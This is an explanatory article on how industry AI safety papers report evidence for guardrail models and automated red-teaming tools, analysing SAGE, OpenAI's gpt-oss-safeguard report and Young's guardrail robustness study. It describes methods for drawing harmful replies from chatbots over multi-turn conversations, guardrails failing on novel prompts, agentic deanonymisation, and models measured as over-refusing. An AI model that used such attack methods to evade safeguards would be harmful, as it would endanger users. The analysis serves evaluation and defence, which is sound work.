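# What industry AI safety papers disclose and what they leave out

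## Industry tracks and what they ask authors to disclose

Companies that build or deploy AI systems also build safety tools, which are software that tests an AI system for harmful behaviour or filters its inputs and outputs. Companies describe many of these tools in research papers, and they submit many of the papers to industry tracks, which are separately reviewed parts of research conferences for work on systems built for real-world use.

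An industry-track paper can rely on data that the company never releases, and it may also omit the code, the prompts, or the names of the products it compares. Conference rules expressly allow private data and generally do not require code, so these omissions are not evidence of bad faith. They do limit what readers can conclude, to a degree that depends on what is missing.

### What a safety tool does and how authors score it

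Some safety tools probe an AI system before or during its use. *SAGE* (Jindal et al., 2025) describes one in which language models take on different personalities, hold long conversations with an AI application and try to draw harmful replies from it. The team ran it on seven language models in three applications. A written policy of rules and categories defines what counts as harmful. When the team tightened the policy on child-focused sexual content, the number of measured defects rose substantially across the applications. A reader without the policy can therefore learn little from a defect rate.

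Other tools work as filters. A guardrail model is a model that classifies prompts or responses as allowed or not allowed. Typically it gives each item a score and flags the item if the score is above a set threshold. To find out how well it does this, its developers run it on a test set, a collection of examples that already carry the right answers. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and the tool produces these counts:

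| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the tool flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 80 out of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the tool flags by mistake, which is 45 out of 900, or 5%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. (The harmonic mean sits nearer the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average does, so a tool cannot get a good F1 by doing well on only one of them.)

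Each of these numbers can be misleading on its own. For example, a tool that flags everything has 100% recall. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the false-positive rate, so a paper that reports recall should also report the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Precision and F1 also depend on how much of the test set is harmful. If the same tool screened a million real prompts, of which 1,000 were harmful, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it would flag 800 harmful prompts and 49,950 harmless ones. Precision would drop from 64% to about 1.6%, and F1 from 0.71 to 0.03. If authors report only F1 and do not give the make-up of the test set, readers cannot work out how many false alarms the tool would raise in use.

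### From 91 submissions to 532

Most of the tracks discussed here belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP). Its conferences include ACL itself, the North American and European chapter meetings (NAACL and EACL), and EMNLP, on empirical methods. The first industry track at any of them ran at NAACL 2018. In ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2018), the track's chairs wrote that they had started it because practical problems are rarely as well defined as laboratory ones, the data are never as clean, and a working system has to meet limits on speed and memory that a research prototype can ignore. They received 91 submissions, rejected six for breaking the submission rules, and accepted 28 of the 85 they sent to reviewers. Industry laboratories submitted 55 of the reviewed papers, and collaborations between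 industry and universities submitted another 25.

EMNLP added its own industry track in 2022. In 2025, the track received a record 449 submissions, a hundred more than the year before, and accepted 193 (ACL, *Proceedings of the Industry Track*, 2025). ACL's 2026 industry track received 532 submissions and accepted 153 (Li, Rehm and Tu, *ACL 2026 Industry Track*, 2026).

The 2026 chairs print an acceptance rate of 34.16%, but their counts, 153 out of 532, give 28.8%. The printed rate would require a total of about 448. The 2018 chairs based their rate (32.9%) on reviewed papers only, and the 2026 chairs may have similarly left out rejected or withdrawn submissions, but they give no second total that would confirm this. The counts are safer to quote than the rate.

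Safety is now an established subject in the track. Li and colleagues sort the 2026 submissions into six groups. One covers safety, trustworthiness and responsible AI, including content moderation and robustness against adversarial inputs, and another covers evaluation. They do not say how many papers fall into each group.

### The ACL 2026 rules

ACL's *Call for Papers* for the 2026 industry track requires authors to classify their paper as deployed, emerging or discovery. An emerging system "need not be deployed or even close", provided there is evidence that its developers intend it for real use. Acceptance to an industry track therefore doesn't show that anyone relies on the tool.

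The most important rule for evidence is that experiments should be "reproducible (though the data may be proprietary)". A reviewer can use it to demand a full description of where the examples came from, who labelled them, how many there were and how the authors computed the score, but cannot look at proprietary examples to check the labels or recompute anything. This allowance was not in the original rules. NAACL's 2018 *Call for Papers* required results to be "repeatable" and had no clause on proprietary data. The newest call, for EACL 2027, keeps the ACL wording and adds that authors do not have to make proprietary data available.

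Papers sometimes combine public and proprietary evidence. ACL's *Proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025) include RAVEN++, a model for finding violations in video advertisements. It filters advertisements rather than AI output, but the problem of evidence is the same. Its developers tested it on public datasets, on proprietary datasets, and in a comparison on a live service. An outside team could at least try to reproduce the results on the public datasets.

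Papers may run to six pages, excluding references and ethical considerations, with a seventh page allowed after acceptance. Because the paper has to be self-contained, the limit makes it fairly easy for a reviewer to check whether the text supports the main claims. It also forces authors to choose what to include. A policy with definitions and borderline cases for a dozen kinds of harm could fill six pages by itself, and the authors still have to describe the tool and report results.

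Material that doesn't fit goes into an appendix, which is optional and which reviewers need not read. The chairs suggest including sample inputs and outputs, pre-processing decisions, model parameters, and other details "necessary for the replication of the work". This is awkward because the details an outsider would need to repeat the experiment may never have been reviewed. The chairs also reserve the right to add a note to papers with very long appendices, saying that reviewers did not have to read them. A full policy in an appendix is still very useful because readers can check it themselves, but the paper's acceptance is not evidence that a reviewer did.

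Authors cannot submit separate supplementary files, except copies of their own overlapping submissions. They can share code by linking to an anonymised repository, but they have no regular way to give reviewers a data file or a log of test runs for confidential inspection. EACL 2027, by contrast, accepts separate files such as software or data. It also rejects without review any paper that lacks a limitations section.

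During review, authors hide their names and their employer, and avoid screenshots or trade names that would reveal either. This lets reviewers judge the work without deferring to a famous company, but it also means they can't tell whether the authors sell one of the products being compared, or whether their company previously announced different numbers.

Anonymity during review is only partial, since authors may post a preprint under their own names at any time. Jindal and co-authors posted SAGE in April 2025, about six months before they posted the version marked as accepted to EMNLP. After acceptance, the chairs tell authors to remove the anonymisation from the final version, which may name institutions and trademarks. The review rules therefore don't explain why a published paper would still refer only to "a production system" or "a commercial filter".

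Two smaller provisions also affect safety papers. Authors need not make detailed comparisons with work that appeared less than three months before the deadline, so a results table may leave out a very recent competitor. The chairs will also reject a paper that involves a sensitive task or sensitive data if it doesn't discuss the ethical issues, but this rule doesn't require the paper to describe its test data.

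### What "reproducible" can mean when the data are private

The word has a technical sense that fits badly with the clause in brackets. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives the current definitions. A second team reproduces a result if it obtains the same result using the first team's artefacts (its data, code, prompts, model weights and settings). It replicates the result if it obtains it using artefacts it developed completely independently. ACM swapped the two terms in 2020 to match usage in other sciences, so "replicated" on an older ACM badge means what "reproduced" means now.

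By these definitions, no outside team can reproduce a score on a private test set. ACL's chairs do not define the word, and presumably mean only that the paper describes the experiment well enough for someone with the data to rerun it. A reviewer can judge that from the text. Outsiders can still attempt a replication by building a guardrail model from the description and collecting their own prompts. If their result agrees with the published one, that is good evidence for the claim, but if it doesn't, they will have trouble telling whether the claim was wrong or their prompts were different.

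### The Web Conference, for comparison

The Web Conference, whose proceedings ACM publishes, filled its 2018 *Industry track* by invitation, drawing on papers that had already passed review in the research tracks. By 2026, the industry track took open submissions and had equal standing with the research tracks.

The Web Conference's *Call for Industry Tracks* for 2026 requires authors to put their names and employers on the submission. They must also describe how they have deployed or released the work, and for how long. A reviewer who knows the company can compare that statement with what is publicly known about its products, which an ACL reviewer cannot do. The main text can be up to eight pages, and up to twelve with an appendix, but here too reviewers need not read past the eighth page.

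The organisers "encourage" authors to release code and data but do not require it. Authors who release material can apply for an "Artifacts Available" badge. A committee then checks that the material exists and relates to the paper, but does not rerun the experiments.

The Web Conference publishes the original submission, the reviews and the discussion for every accepted paper, which ACL does not promise to do in its industry call. This difference is probably the more valuable one for later readers, because they can see if a reviewer asked for the size of the test set and the authors declined to give it.

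### Whether the Responsible NLP checklist applies

ACL's Responsible NLP Research checklist would help with all this if it covered industry papers. It has 23 questions, which authors answer when they submit through ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for ACL's research papers. Several questions bear directly on safety tools. Authors say whether they reported the number of examples and how they split them between training and testing, whether a score comes from a single run or an average, which versions and settings of existing software they used, and what instructions they gave to human annotators. They point to a section of the paper for each "yes" and give a reason or supply the missing information for each "no". A justified "no" is not grounds for rejection.

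Reviewers have always used the completed checklists, but conferences did not usually publish them. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that they would appear alongside accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences. The announcement makes no exception for industry papers, but there seems to be one in practice. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 1,809 EMNLP 2025 checklists from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a companion track for further accepted papers, but they report that public checklists were unavailable for the industry track. They do not say whether industry authors completed checklists privately.

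The ACL 2026 industry track does not use ACL Rolling Review, and its call does not require a checklist. According to ACL's *Industry Track Chair Handbook*, the track's chairs write their own review guidelines and review form, so the questions reviewers answer can change from one conference to the next. Readers have no reason to expect a published checklist with an industry-track paper, and they can infer nothing from its absence.

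How much is lost is debatable. In the main track, Jinnath and Zhao found that about 45% of the reasons given for a "no" were empty or no more than ten words long, and that 281 checklists contained at least one logical contradiction, such as denying any use of data or code and then claiming to have documented it. Word count is a crude test, since "the data belong to our customers" is a good reason in six words. But the reason was blank for 213 of those "no" answers, and Jinnath and Zhao want the form to stop accepting blanks. They also found that authors answered "yes" more often on data and experiments than on ethics and societal impact, which suggests the checklist works best where industry papers tend to need it. Readers would learn even from a string of "no" answers that the authors had considered the questions and decided to withhold something, which they can't tell at present.

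### Peer-reviewed papers, technical reports and system cards

Companies also describe safety tools in documents they publish themselves. A technical report is similar to a paper, but the company publishes it without submitting it to a conference. A developer releases a system card with an AI system, usually to describe what the system can do, how the developer tested it for safety and what safeguards are in place. The company decides what to include in both kinds of document and when to publish them, and it doesn't need an outside reviewer's approval.

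An industry-track paper must pass independent review. At ACL 2026, each submission had at least three reviewers, the authors could respond to them, and most submissions were not accepted. If a reviewer objects that a comparison is missing or that the conclusion goes beyond the results, the authors have a strong incentive to fix the problem. However, reviewers work from the paper. When the test data are private, they see no more of the data than later readers will, and the rules don't call for them to run the tool.

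A company can make a technical report as long as it likes, so it has room to print a whole policy, a full set of results by category and every prompt, while a conference author has six pages and an appendix that reviewers may skip. A detailed report without peer review can therefore be easier to check than a reviewed paper on the same tool. Often both exist, because authors post a preprint first and submit it later, and the two versions may differ. It helps to find the longer one and to note which one the reviewers saw.

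## Listing a paper's claims and the evidence each one needs

A reviewer can start by listing a safety paper's claims and, next to each one, what someone would need to check it. Omissions rarely affect every claim equally. A missing policy, for example, undermines a count of harmful replies but not a claim about how fast a filter runs.

### Separating measurements from conclusions

The measurement "This filter flags 90% of the harmful prompts in our test set" and the conclusion "This filter is safe enough to deploy" need separate entries on the list, because the measurement can be right and the conclusion still wrong.

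A reader can accept the conclusion based on this measurement only if they believe that the test prompts resemble what real users send, that the false-positive rate is tolerable, and that the company will deploy the same model with the same threshold. They also have to accept that the filter will miss about one harmful prompt in ten. That might be fine for a filter that catches swearing, but not for one that is the only protection against requests for help with a bomb. Testing the filter can't determine how many misses are acceptable, so authors who call a tool safe enough should state what miss rate they consider acceptable and why.

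*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026; NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference) distinguishes "descriptive" claims, which report measurements, from "normative" ones. A claim is normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy implications argue for a deployment decision, or argue that a safeguard is adequate or that a model has or hasn't reached some level of danger. For example, a filter's 90% recall is descriptive in a results table, but it becomes part of a normative claim if the abstract uses it to recommend the filter for a children's app. Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote the rule for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, but it works just as well for a small guardrail model.

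### Five types of claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims into five types and list what a reader needs to evaluate each one:

| Type of claim | Example | What a reader needs | What is typically missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a benchmark | Prompts, instructions for the judge, model version, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions for raters, reasons for the pass mark |
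| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% | Training settings, reward model, evaluation code, the original model | Reward model, evaluation code |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no dangerous increase in help with weapons | Test procedure, the limit for "dangerous" and the reasons for it, scope of the test set | Test procedure, reasons for the limit |
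| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreak prompts, the principles used in training, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreak prompts, scoring rules |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope and method of the evaluation, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method, access for independent testers |

A reward model scores a system's outputs during training so that the system learns to produce better ones. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

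The last column is the team's judgement of what papers usually leave out, and they don't back it with a count. It doesn't always fit their own examples. For instance, the harmlessness example uses HarmBench, a benchmark whose prompts are public. The column of needed artefacts is more useful because readers can check any paper against it.

Claims about safety tools don't fit exactly into the five types. A claim about a guardrail model's recall is closest to a harmlessness claim, but readers also need the threshold and the false-positive rate. A claim that a new filter is better than the old one is more like the alignment example, because readers can't check it without the old filter. One sentence can also contain two claims. For example, "Our filter catches 90% of attacks, 15 points more than the leading product" needs evidence about the filter and separate evidence about the product.

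Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose that authors state the scope of each claim: which version of the system they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which other components were running, and what uncertainty remains. Their example is an invented paper whose main claim is that a model called Frontier-7B stays under a limit for dangerous help on 2,400 internal prompts. According to the scope statement, the model was tested offline, with the other safeguards switched off and without the extra software that lets a model act as an agent. The claim therefore doesn't cover agents, which a reader of the headline result could easily miss.

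The example also says that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. This slip shows why it helps to write claims out in full. The exercise is part of a proposal for three tiers of disclosure, but readers can do it for any paper, whether or not its authors did.

### How SAGE works

Microsoft's SAGE, the automated tester from the previous section, is good practice material because its developers disclose a lot. They start with a written description of the application and a written harm policy. They created three test applications (a plain assistant, a medical specialist and a financial specialist) by giving the same models different instructions. Their three policies cover sexual content, violence and misinformation.

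The paper includes the policies in full, so readers can disagree with them. For example, the violence policy classifies a graphic description of a stabbing victim as harmful, a rule that would also cover a lot of crime fiction. The misinformation policy gives "AI will eventually enslave humanity" as an example of a harmful claim.

The rest of the process has three steps:

1. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, writes opening questions called seeds. It writes them in batches of ten, five direct and five disguised, and varies the style and the supposed age of the user. The team used 900 seeds, or 100 for each pairing of an application with a policy.
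2. A second language model plays the user. It receives a seed, part of the policy and a personality based on the Big Five, a psychological model with five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism. Each trait is either high or low, which gives 2⁵ = 32 personalities. The simulated user begins with harmless messages and steers towards harm over a maximum of five, six or seven turns.
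3. GPT-4o then acts as the judge model. It reads the conversation alongside the policy and marks the whole conversation as defective if any of the application's replies broke the policy. It also records the turn in which this happened. A separate prompt checks for refusals.

The defect rate is the share of conversations with a harmful reply, and the refusal rate is the share in which the application refused. With 900 seeds and seven models, the design calls for 6,300 conversations. Overall, the judge found defects in 6.69% of them and refusals in 27.77%. Llama-2 13B had the lowest defect rate (2.57%) but refused in half of its conversations, while Mistral 7B had the highest (9.83%) and refused in about 14%. These models are all old now, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

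### A claim list for SAGE

Jindal and colleagues make several claims on the basis of these conversations. Five of them are enough to show how the list works:

| Claim | Measurement behind it | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm increases with conversation length | Defect rates of 5.7%, 6.7% and 7.9% with at most five, six and seven turns | The conversations, and the turn in which each defect occurred |
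| The user's personality affects safety | A defect rate of 13.33% when all five traits are high, against 6.69% overall | A record of which seeds went with which personality |
| High refusal rates make some models less useful | Llama-2 7B refused in 54% of conversations | Refusal rates in harmless conversations |
| GPT-4o best balances safety and usefulness | An index of 78.08%, against 77.78% for Mistral 7B | The formula, and the uncertainty in both figures |
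| The judge model is reliable | Precision of 0.81 to 0.85 and recall of 0.84 to 0.89 on the three harm policies | The experts' labels and instructions, and the make-up of their sample |

The measurement behind the claim about length looks sound, and the difference between five and seven turns is statistically significant. But a longer conversation also contains more replies that could go wrong. Dividing each of the three defect rates by the maximum number of turns gives 1.14%, 1.12% and 1.13% per turn, which is what one would expect if every turn carried the same small risk. Jindal and colleagues mention this possibility and another, that subtle attacks work better when they build up over time. The judge records where each defect occurred, so its output could help distinguish between the two explanations.

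The personality claim needs more care. Each model had as many conversations as there were seeds, so each seed went to a single personality, and each personality received only about 28 seeds. Comparing two personalities therefore also means comparing two sets of questions. This could matter a great deal, because defect rates ranged from 1.7% for the financial assistant under the violence policy to 23.6% for the plain assistant under the sexual-content policy. A personality that happened to receive many sexual-content seeds for the plain assistant would look dangerous regardless of its traits. The comparison between high and low extraversion (7.51% against 5.85%) is more reliable because each side averages over 16 personalities.

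The two claims about usefulness go furthest beyond the data. In every conversation, the simulated user was trying to get a harmful reply. One seed is a question about how to invest in sex trafficking, which an assistant should refuse to answer. Other seeds should get an answer, such as a question about whether baking soda shrinks tumours. The refusal rate counts refusals of both kinds. To measure whether a model refuses too much, the team would need conversations with users who want nothing harmful, just as a filter's developers need harmless prompts to measure false positives.

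Jindal and colleagues' index multiplies the share of conversations without a defect by the share without a refusal. For GPT-4o this is 0.943 × 0.828, or about 78%. They conclude that larger models like GPT-4o strike the best balance, but Mistral 7B, a smaller model, scores only 0.3 points lower. When they repeated the GPT-4o conversations with the same seeds, the refusal rate changed by 0.45 points. The index values are real measurements, but they don't support a ranking of these two models.

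### What SAGE's developers release and what readers take on trust

The paper's appendix contains the policies, the application descriptions and the main prompts, and the team refers readers to a code repository for the longer versions with worked examples. The team also says it is making all the generated data public. The first author's GitHub profile, Madhur-1, lists a public Python repository called SageLLMSafetyEval. The listing doesn't guarantee that the repository is complete, so a reader who wants to reproduce the results should check for the full prompts, the conversations, the judge's output and the record of which personality went with which seed.

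A reader would also need the conversation files to trace two small discrepancies in the preprint, neither of which changes a conclusion. First, the percentages for each model fit 895 conversations rather than the planned 900. GPT-4o's defect rate of 5.70%, for example, is 51 out of 895, and no whole number out of 900 gives that figure. The breakdown by policy suggests that all five missing conversations belong to the sexual-content category. Second, the overall defect rate is 6.69% in one table and 7.0% in another.

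The April preprint also lacks the result about the tighter policy on child-focused sexual content, so a list of claims based on it would be incomplete.

GPT-4o's part in the experiment is harder to assess because it wrote the seeds, was one of the seven tested models, and judged all the conversations, including its own. A model might rate replies that resemble its own more favorably, which would lower its measured defect rate. Jindal and colleagues compared the judge with human experts but reported the results by policy, not by tested model, so their figures can't rule this out. Anyone with the conversations could rerun the judging with a different model and see if GPT-4o's position changes.

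For the comparison with humans, three in-house safety experts labelled between 125 and 150 conversations for each judging prompt, and the team treated their consensus as the right answer. By that standard, about one in five conversations the judge flagged under the violence policy were not harmful. Errors like these carry over into the published defect rates, although readers can sometimes correct for them. In-house experts may understand the policy best, but they may also share assumptions that outsiders would question. An outsider could look for such assumptions in the experts' individual labels and instructions, so these are worth searching for separately from the generated data.

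### Cohen's kappa

Papers often support human labels with a figure for how well the raters agreed. The simplest is the percentage of items that received the same label, but raters who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time even if they never identify the same harmful item. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement one would expect by chance, p_e:

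κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two raters label the same 200 conversations, and each calls 180 of them harmless and 20 harmful. They agree on 175 harmless and 15 harmful ones, so their observed agreement is 190/200, or 95%. If each had assigned the same number of each label at random, both would say "harmless" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "harmful" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for an expected agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72.

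The same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90 if each rater had called half the conversations harmful. If each rater had instead flagged only five conversations, with no overlap, agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would be slightly below zero. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper gives only the percentage.

Jindal and colleagues report a high Cohen's kappa, above 0.8, for every judging prompt. But Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and they had three experts, so they must have combined several comparisons somehow. Their wording also leaves it unclear whether the experts agreed with each other or with GPT-4o.

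A reader who knew how many of the 125 misinformation conversations were harmful could work out which meaning is possible. If half were harmful, the judge's precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.84 would give it a kappa of only about 0.64 against the experts' consensus. The kappa could exceed 0.8 only if less than roughly an eighth of the conversations were harmful.

Even a very high kappa shows only that raters applied the policy consistently, because raters who misread a rule in the same way will still agree.

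### A blank disclosure table

Readers can use the claim list to see which artefacts matter, and the table below to record whether the authors provide them. The options under "Status" are "public", "described", "withheld", "not mentioned" and "not applicable". "Described" means the authors explain what the item is but don't release it, and "withheld" means they say they are keeping it private. "Claims affected" is for the claims that depend on the item, identified by their numbers on the claim list.

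SAGE's policy is public, and no threshold applies because the judge answers yes or no. SAGE at least describes the experts' labels, and a reader would check the repository before making a stronger claim.

| Item | What to look for | Status | Where to find it | Claims affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Test examples, their source and number, and the share that is harmful | | | |
| Labels | Who assigned them, with what instructions, and how well the raters agreed | | | |
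| Policy | Full definitions, with borderline cases | | | |
| Code | Everything needed to run the tool and compute the scores | | | |
| Prompts | Full text for the tool, any simulated user and the judge model | | | |
| Model version | Exact name, date and settings of every model used | | | |
| Threshold | Its value, how the authors chose it, and the false-positive rate it gives | | | |
| Baseline | Name, version and settings of whatever the tool is compared with | | | |
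| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, number of runs and variation between them | | | |

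## Judging results on test data nobody else can see

Industry tracks let authors keep their test data private, so readers will sometimes have to write "withheld" in the first row of the disclosure table. That entry could describe a company that publishes the number of examples, their source, the labelling rules and the share that are harmful, or one that publishes only the score. How much disclosure readers can fairly expect depends on why the company is withholding the data.

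### What each reason for withholding can justify

Real conversations can reveal who took part in them, even with the names removed. In December 2025, the AI developer Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, with some details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) picked out 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and used a language model with web search to trace six of them to specific publications. Some of these were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches.

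Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was a courtesy, not a privacy safeguard. A chatbot's users may never have agreed to such a release, so privacy is a strong reason to withhold their messages. But it doesn't justify withholding facts about the test set, because a company identifies nobody by reporting, for example, that the set holds 4,000 messages from one month of traffic, that 3% are harmful and that two people labelled each message.

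Some test items are too dangerous to publish, such as a prompt that reliably gets past the safeguards of a product in use. Young (2025) withheld detailed prompt templates from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* for this reason, but still printed sample prompts and the number of prompts in each category. A whole test set is rarely too dangerous to publish. Readers need the harmless prompts to check the false-positive rate, and those are almost never dangerous. Even a request for something harmful is usually less dangerous than the answer.

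A test loses much of its value once its examples and labels enter a model's training data. This problem, called contamination, is a reason to withhold both while the test is in use, but not afterward. Even while it is in use, a company can describe the test and give a few outsiders controlled access to it.

Labelled data also has commercial value. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail model that the security company Sangfor put into production in March 2026. The model was trained on about 200,000 records, most of which Sangfor's staff made to clients' requirements. A competitor could save a lot of work by copying these records, and the clients might object to their release. But a test set is usually much smaller, and a few dozen examples from it would save a competitor very little. Sangfor published the size, languages and broad origin of even its training data.

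None of these reasons applies to the number of examples, their source or how people labelled them. Withholding the labelling rules is the easiest to defend, since a company could argue that detailed rules help people write messages that stay just within them. Jindal and co-authors still printed SAGE's policies in full.

### The gpt-oss-safeguard report

In October 2025, OpenAI released two guardrail models called gpt-oss-safeguard, in 120b and 20b sizes. They read a policy that the user supplies along with the content, reason in writing and then give a verdict, whereas many guardrail models learn a fixed policy in training. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they are an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that checks the outputs of the company's own products. Anyone can download the weights of the two models, but Safety Reasoner remains private.

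The test results are in a short technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Most of the report evaluates the models as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against. Two small tables contain all the evidence on how well the models classify content.

In OpenAI's internal test, each model had to classify a text under several policies at once, and it got credit only if all its answers matched the reference labels. OpenAI calls the share of completely correct texts "multi-policy accuracy". It also tested the models on two public datasets: a moderation set it released with a 2022 paper, and ToxicChat, which consists of messages from users of an open-source chatbot.

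| Model | Public weights | Internal test (multi-policy accuracy) | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Yes | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | No | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | No | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

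The last two rows are the general-purpose models from which OpenAI made the safeguard versions, and gpt-5-thinking is a much larger general-purpose model.

OpenAI doesn't say how many texts or policies the internal test included, where the texts came from, who set the reference labels or how well the labelers agreed. It also reports no error margins.

The meaning of a 46.3% score depends heavily on the number of policies. If a model's mistakes on different policies were independent, this score would correspond to 68% accuracy on each policy with two policies, 86% with five and 93% with ten. The share of harmless texts matters too, because a model that never flagged anything would also score 46.3% if 46.3% of the texts broke no policy.

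OpenAI concludes that both safeguard models outperform gpt-5-thinking, and calls this especially surprising because they are so small. The larger one leads by 3.1 points and the smaller one by only 0.4. If the scores came from independent samples, the larger model's lead would be statistically significant with about 2,000 texts per model, and the smaller model's only with about 118,000. The models were presumably tested on the same texts, in which case fewer would be enough, and how many would depend on how often two models disagreed. Readers can't tell whether the smaller model's lead is real, and it would help a great deal if OpenAI published the number of texts.

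### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside OpenAI can recompute the internal scores. Outsiders can run four of the six models on the public datasets, but they may not get the same F1 because the report doesn't include the policies or prompt OpenAI used. OpenAI used its internal policies, with one of them adapted, for the 2022 set and a short handwritten prompt for ToxicChat. It has published policies for these models on risks to teenagers, such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges, but it doesn't say it used them in any of these tests.

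ToxicChat has one label for toxicity and another for attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so testers must decide how to combine the two into a single verdict. *CourtGuard* (2026) lists this as one of three main causes of disagreement with ToxicChat's labels. OpenAI doesn't explain how it combined the two labels or which part of the dataset it used.

Both safeguard models beat the gpt-oss models they came from on all three tests, so the public results also support the claim that the extra training helped. The claim about gpt-5-thinking is weaker, because gpt-5-thinking did better than both safeguard models on ToxicChat. Safety Reasoner leads the larger safeguard model by 5.9 points on the internal test but only 2 points on ToxicChat, and it has no lead on the 2022 set.

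The internal test may be harder and leave more room for differences between models. Safety Reasoner may also have had the most practice if the test used the same policies as its training, or labels from the same experts, because OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. A sentence on how far the training and test policies overlap would help readers choose between these explanations without revealing any test items.

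Public weights also let outsiders build a similar test. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used four language models to generate the 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies in *SafePyramid*, and published them. Like OpenAI, they count only fully correct answers, which here means identifying the exact set of rules that a conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules per policy, the larger safeguard model scored 38.6% and the smaller one 36.8%. When the rules had exceptions and conditions, both scored about 2%. The larger model's score rose to 42.3% when Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time and arranged the relevant context in advance.

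These scores can't confirm or refute OpenAI's, because the texts are different and OpenAI scored whole policies, not single rules. But they do show prospective users that the same model can be nearly useless or fairly good depending on how they present the policy to it.

### Young's test with new prompts

The best argument for secret tests is that scores on public datasets may be too high. These datasets have been online for years, and any of the models in OpenAI's table may have trained on them. According to *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of tools that detect malicious prompts, several widely used public datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of any modern detector built on a foundation model.

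Young tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

By the paper's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. (The paper's listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than its stated total, so these counts are slightly uncertain.) Young also gives each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which lets readers estimate the share of harmful prompts it caught. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't explain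 its fall in accuracy. Granite Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, so the mix may explain most of its small drop.

Granite Guardian's stability is therefore weak evidence that it is a good guardrail model. When a model misses half the harmful prompts and misclassifies a third of the harmless ones, its accuracy has less room to fall. A larger version, 3.3-8B, scored 84.8% on the public prompts and lost 37.9 points on the new ones. Young also puts the margin of error on the new prompts at 8.2 points, which is more than the 6.5 points the smaller version lost but far less than the 57.2 points Qwen3Guard lost.

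Young did not compare the prompts with any model's training data, and acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. The new prompts were less openly harmful than the public ones, so a guardrail model could do worse on them even if it had never seen the public ones.

Some of the labels are also debatable. The printed samples include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a customer's request for a late refund after a death in the family. Both apparently counted as prompts to block. A guardrail model that lets them through may be applying its own policy correctly. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (kappa 0.89), but they may have been applying a policy that the models were never meant to enforce.

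To isolate the effect of contamination, a tester would need new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty, with labels based on the same policy. Young's results are still a good reason not to rely on public scores alone. They are persuasive partly because readers know how many new prompts there were and can dispute the samples. Readers can't do this when a company publishes only a score from a secret test.

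### Contamination that developers can find themselves

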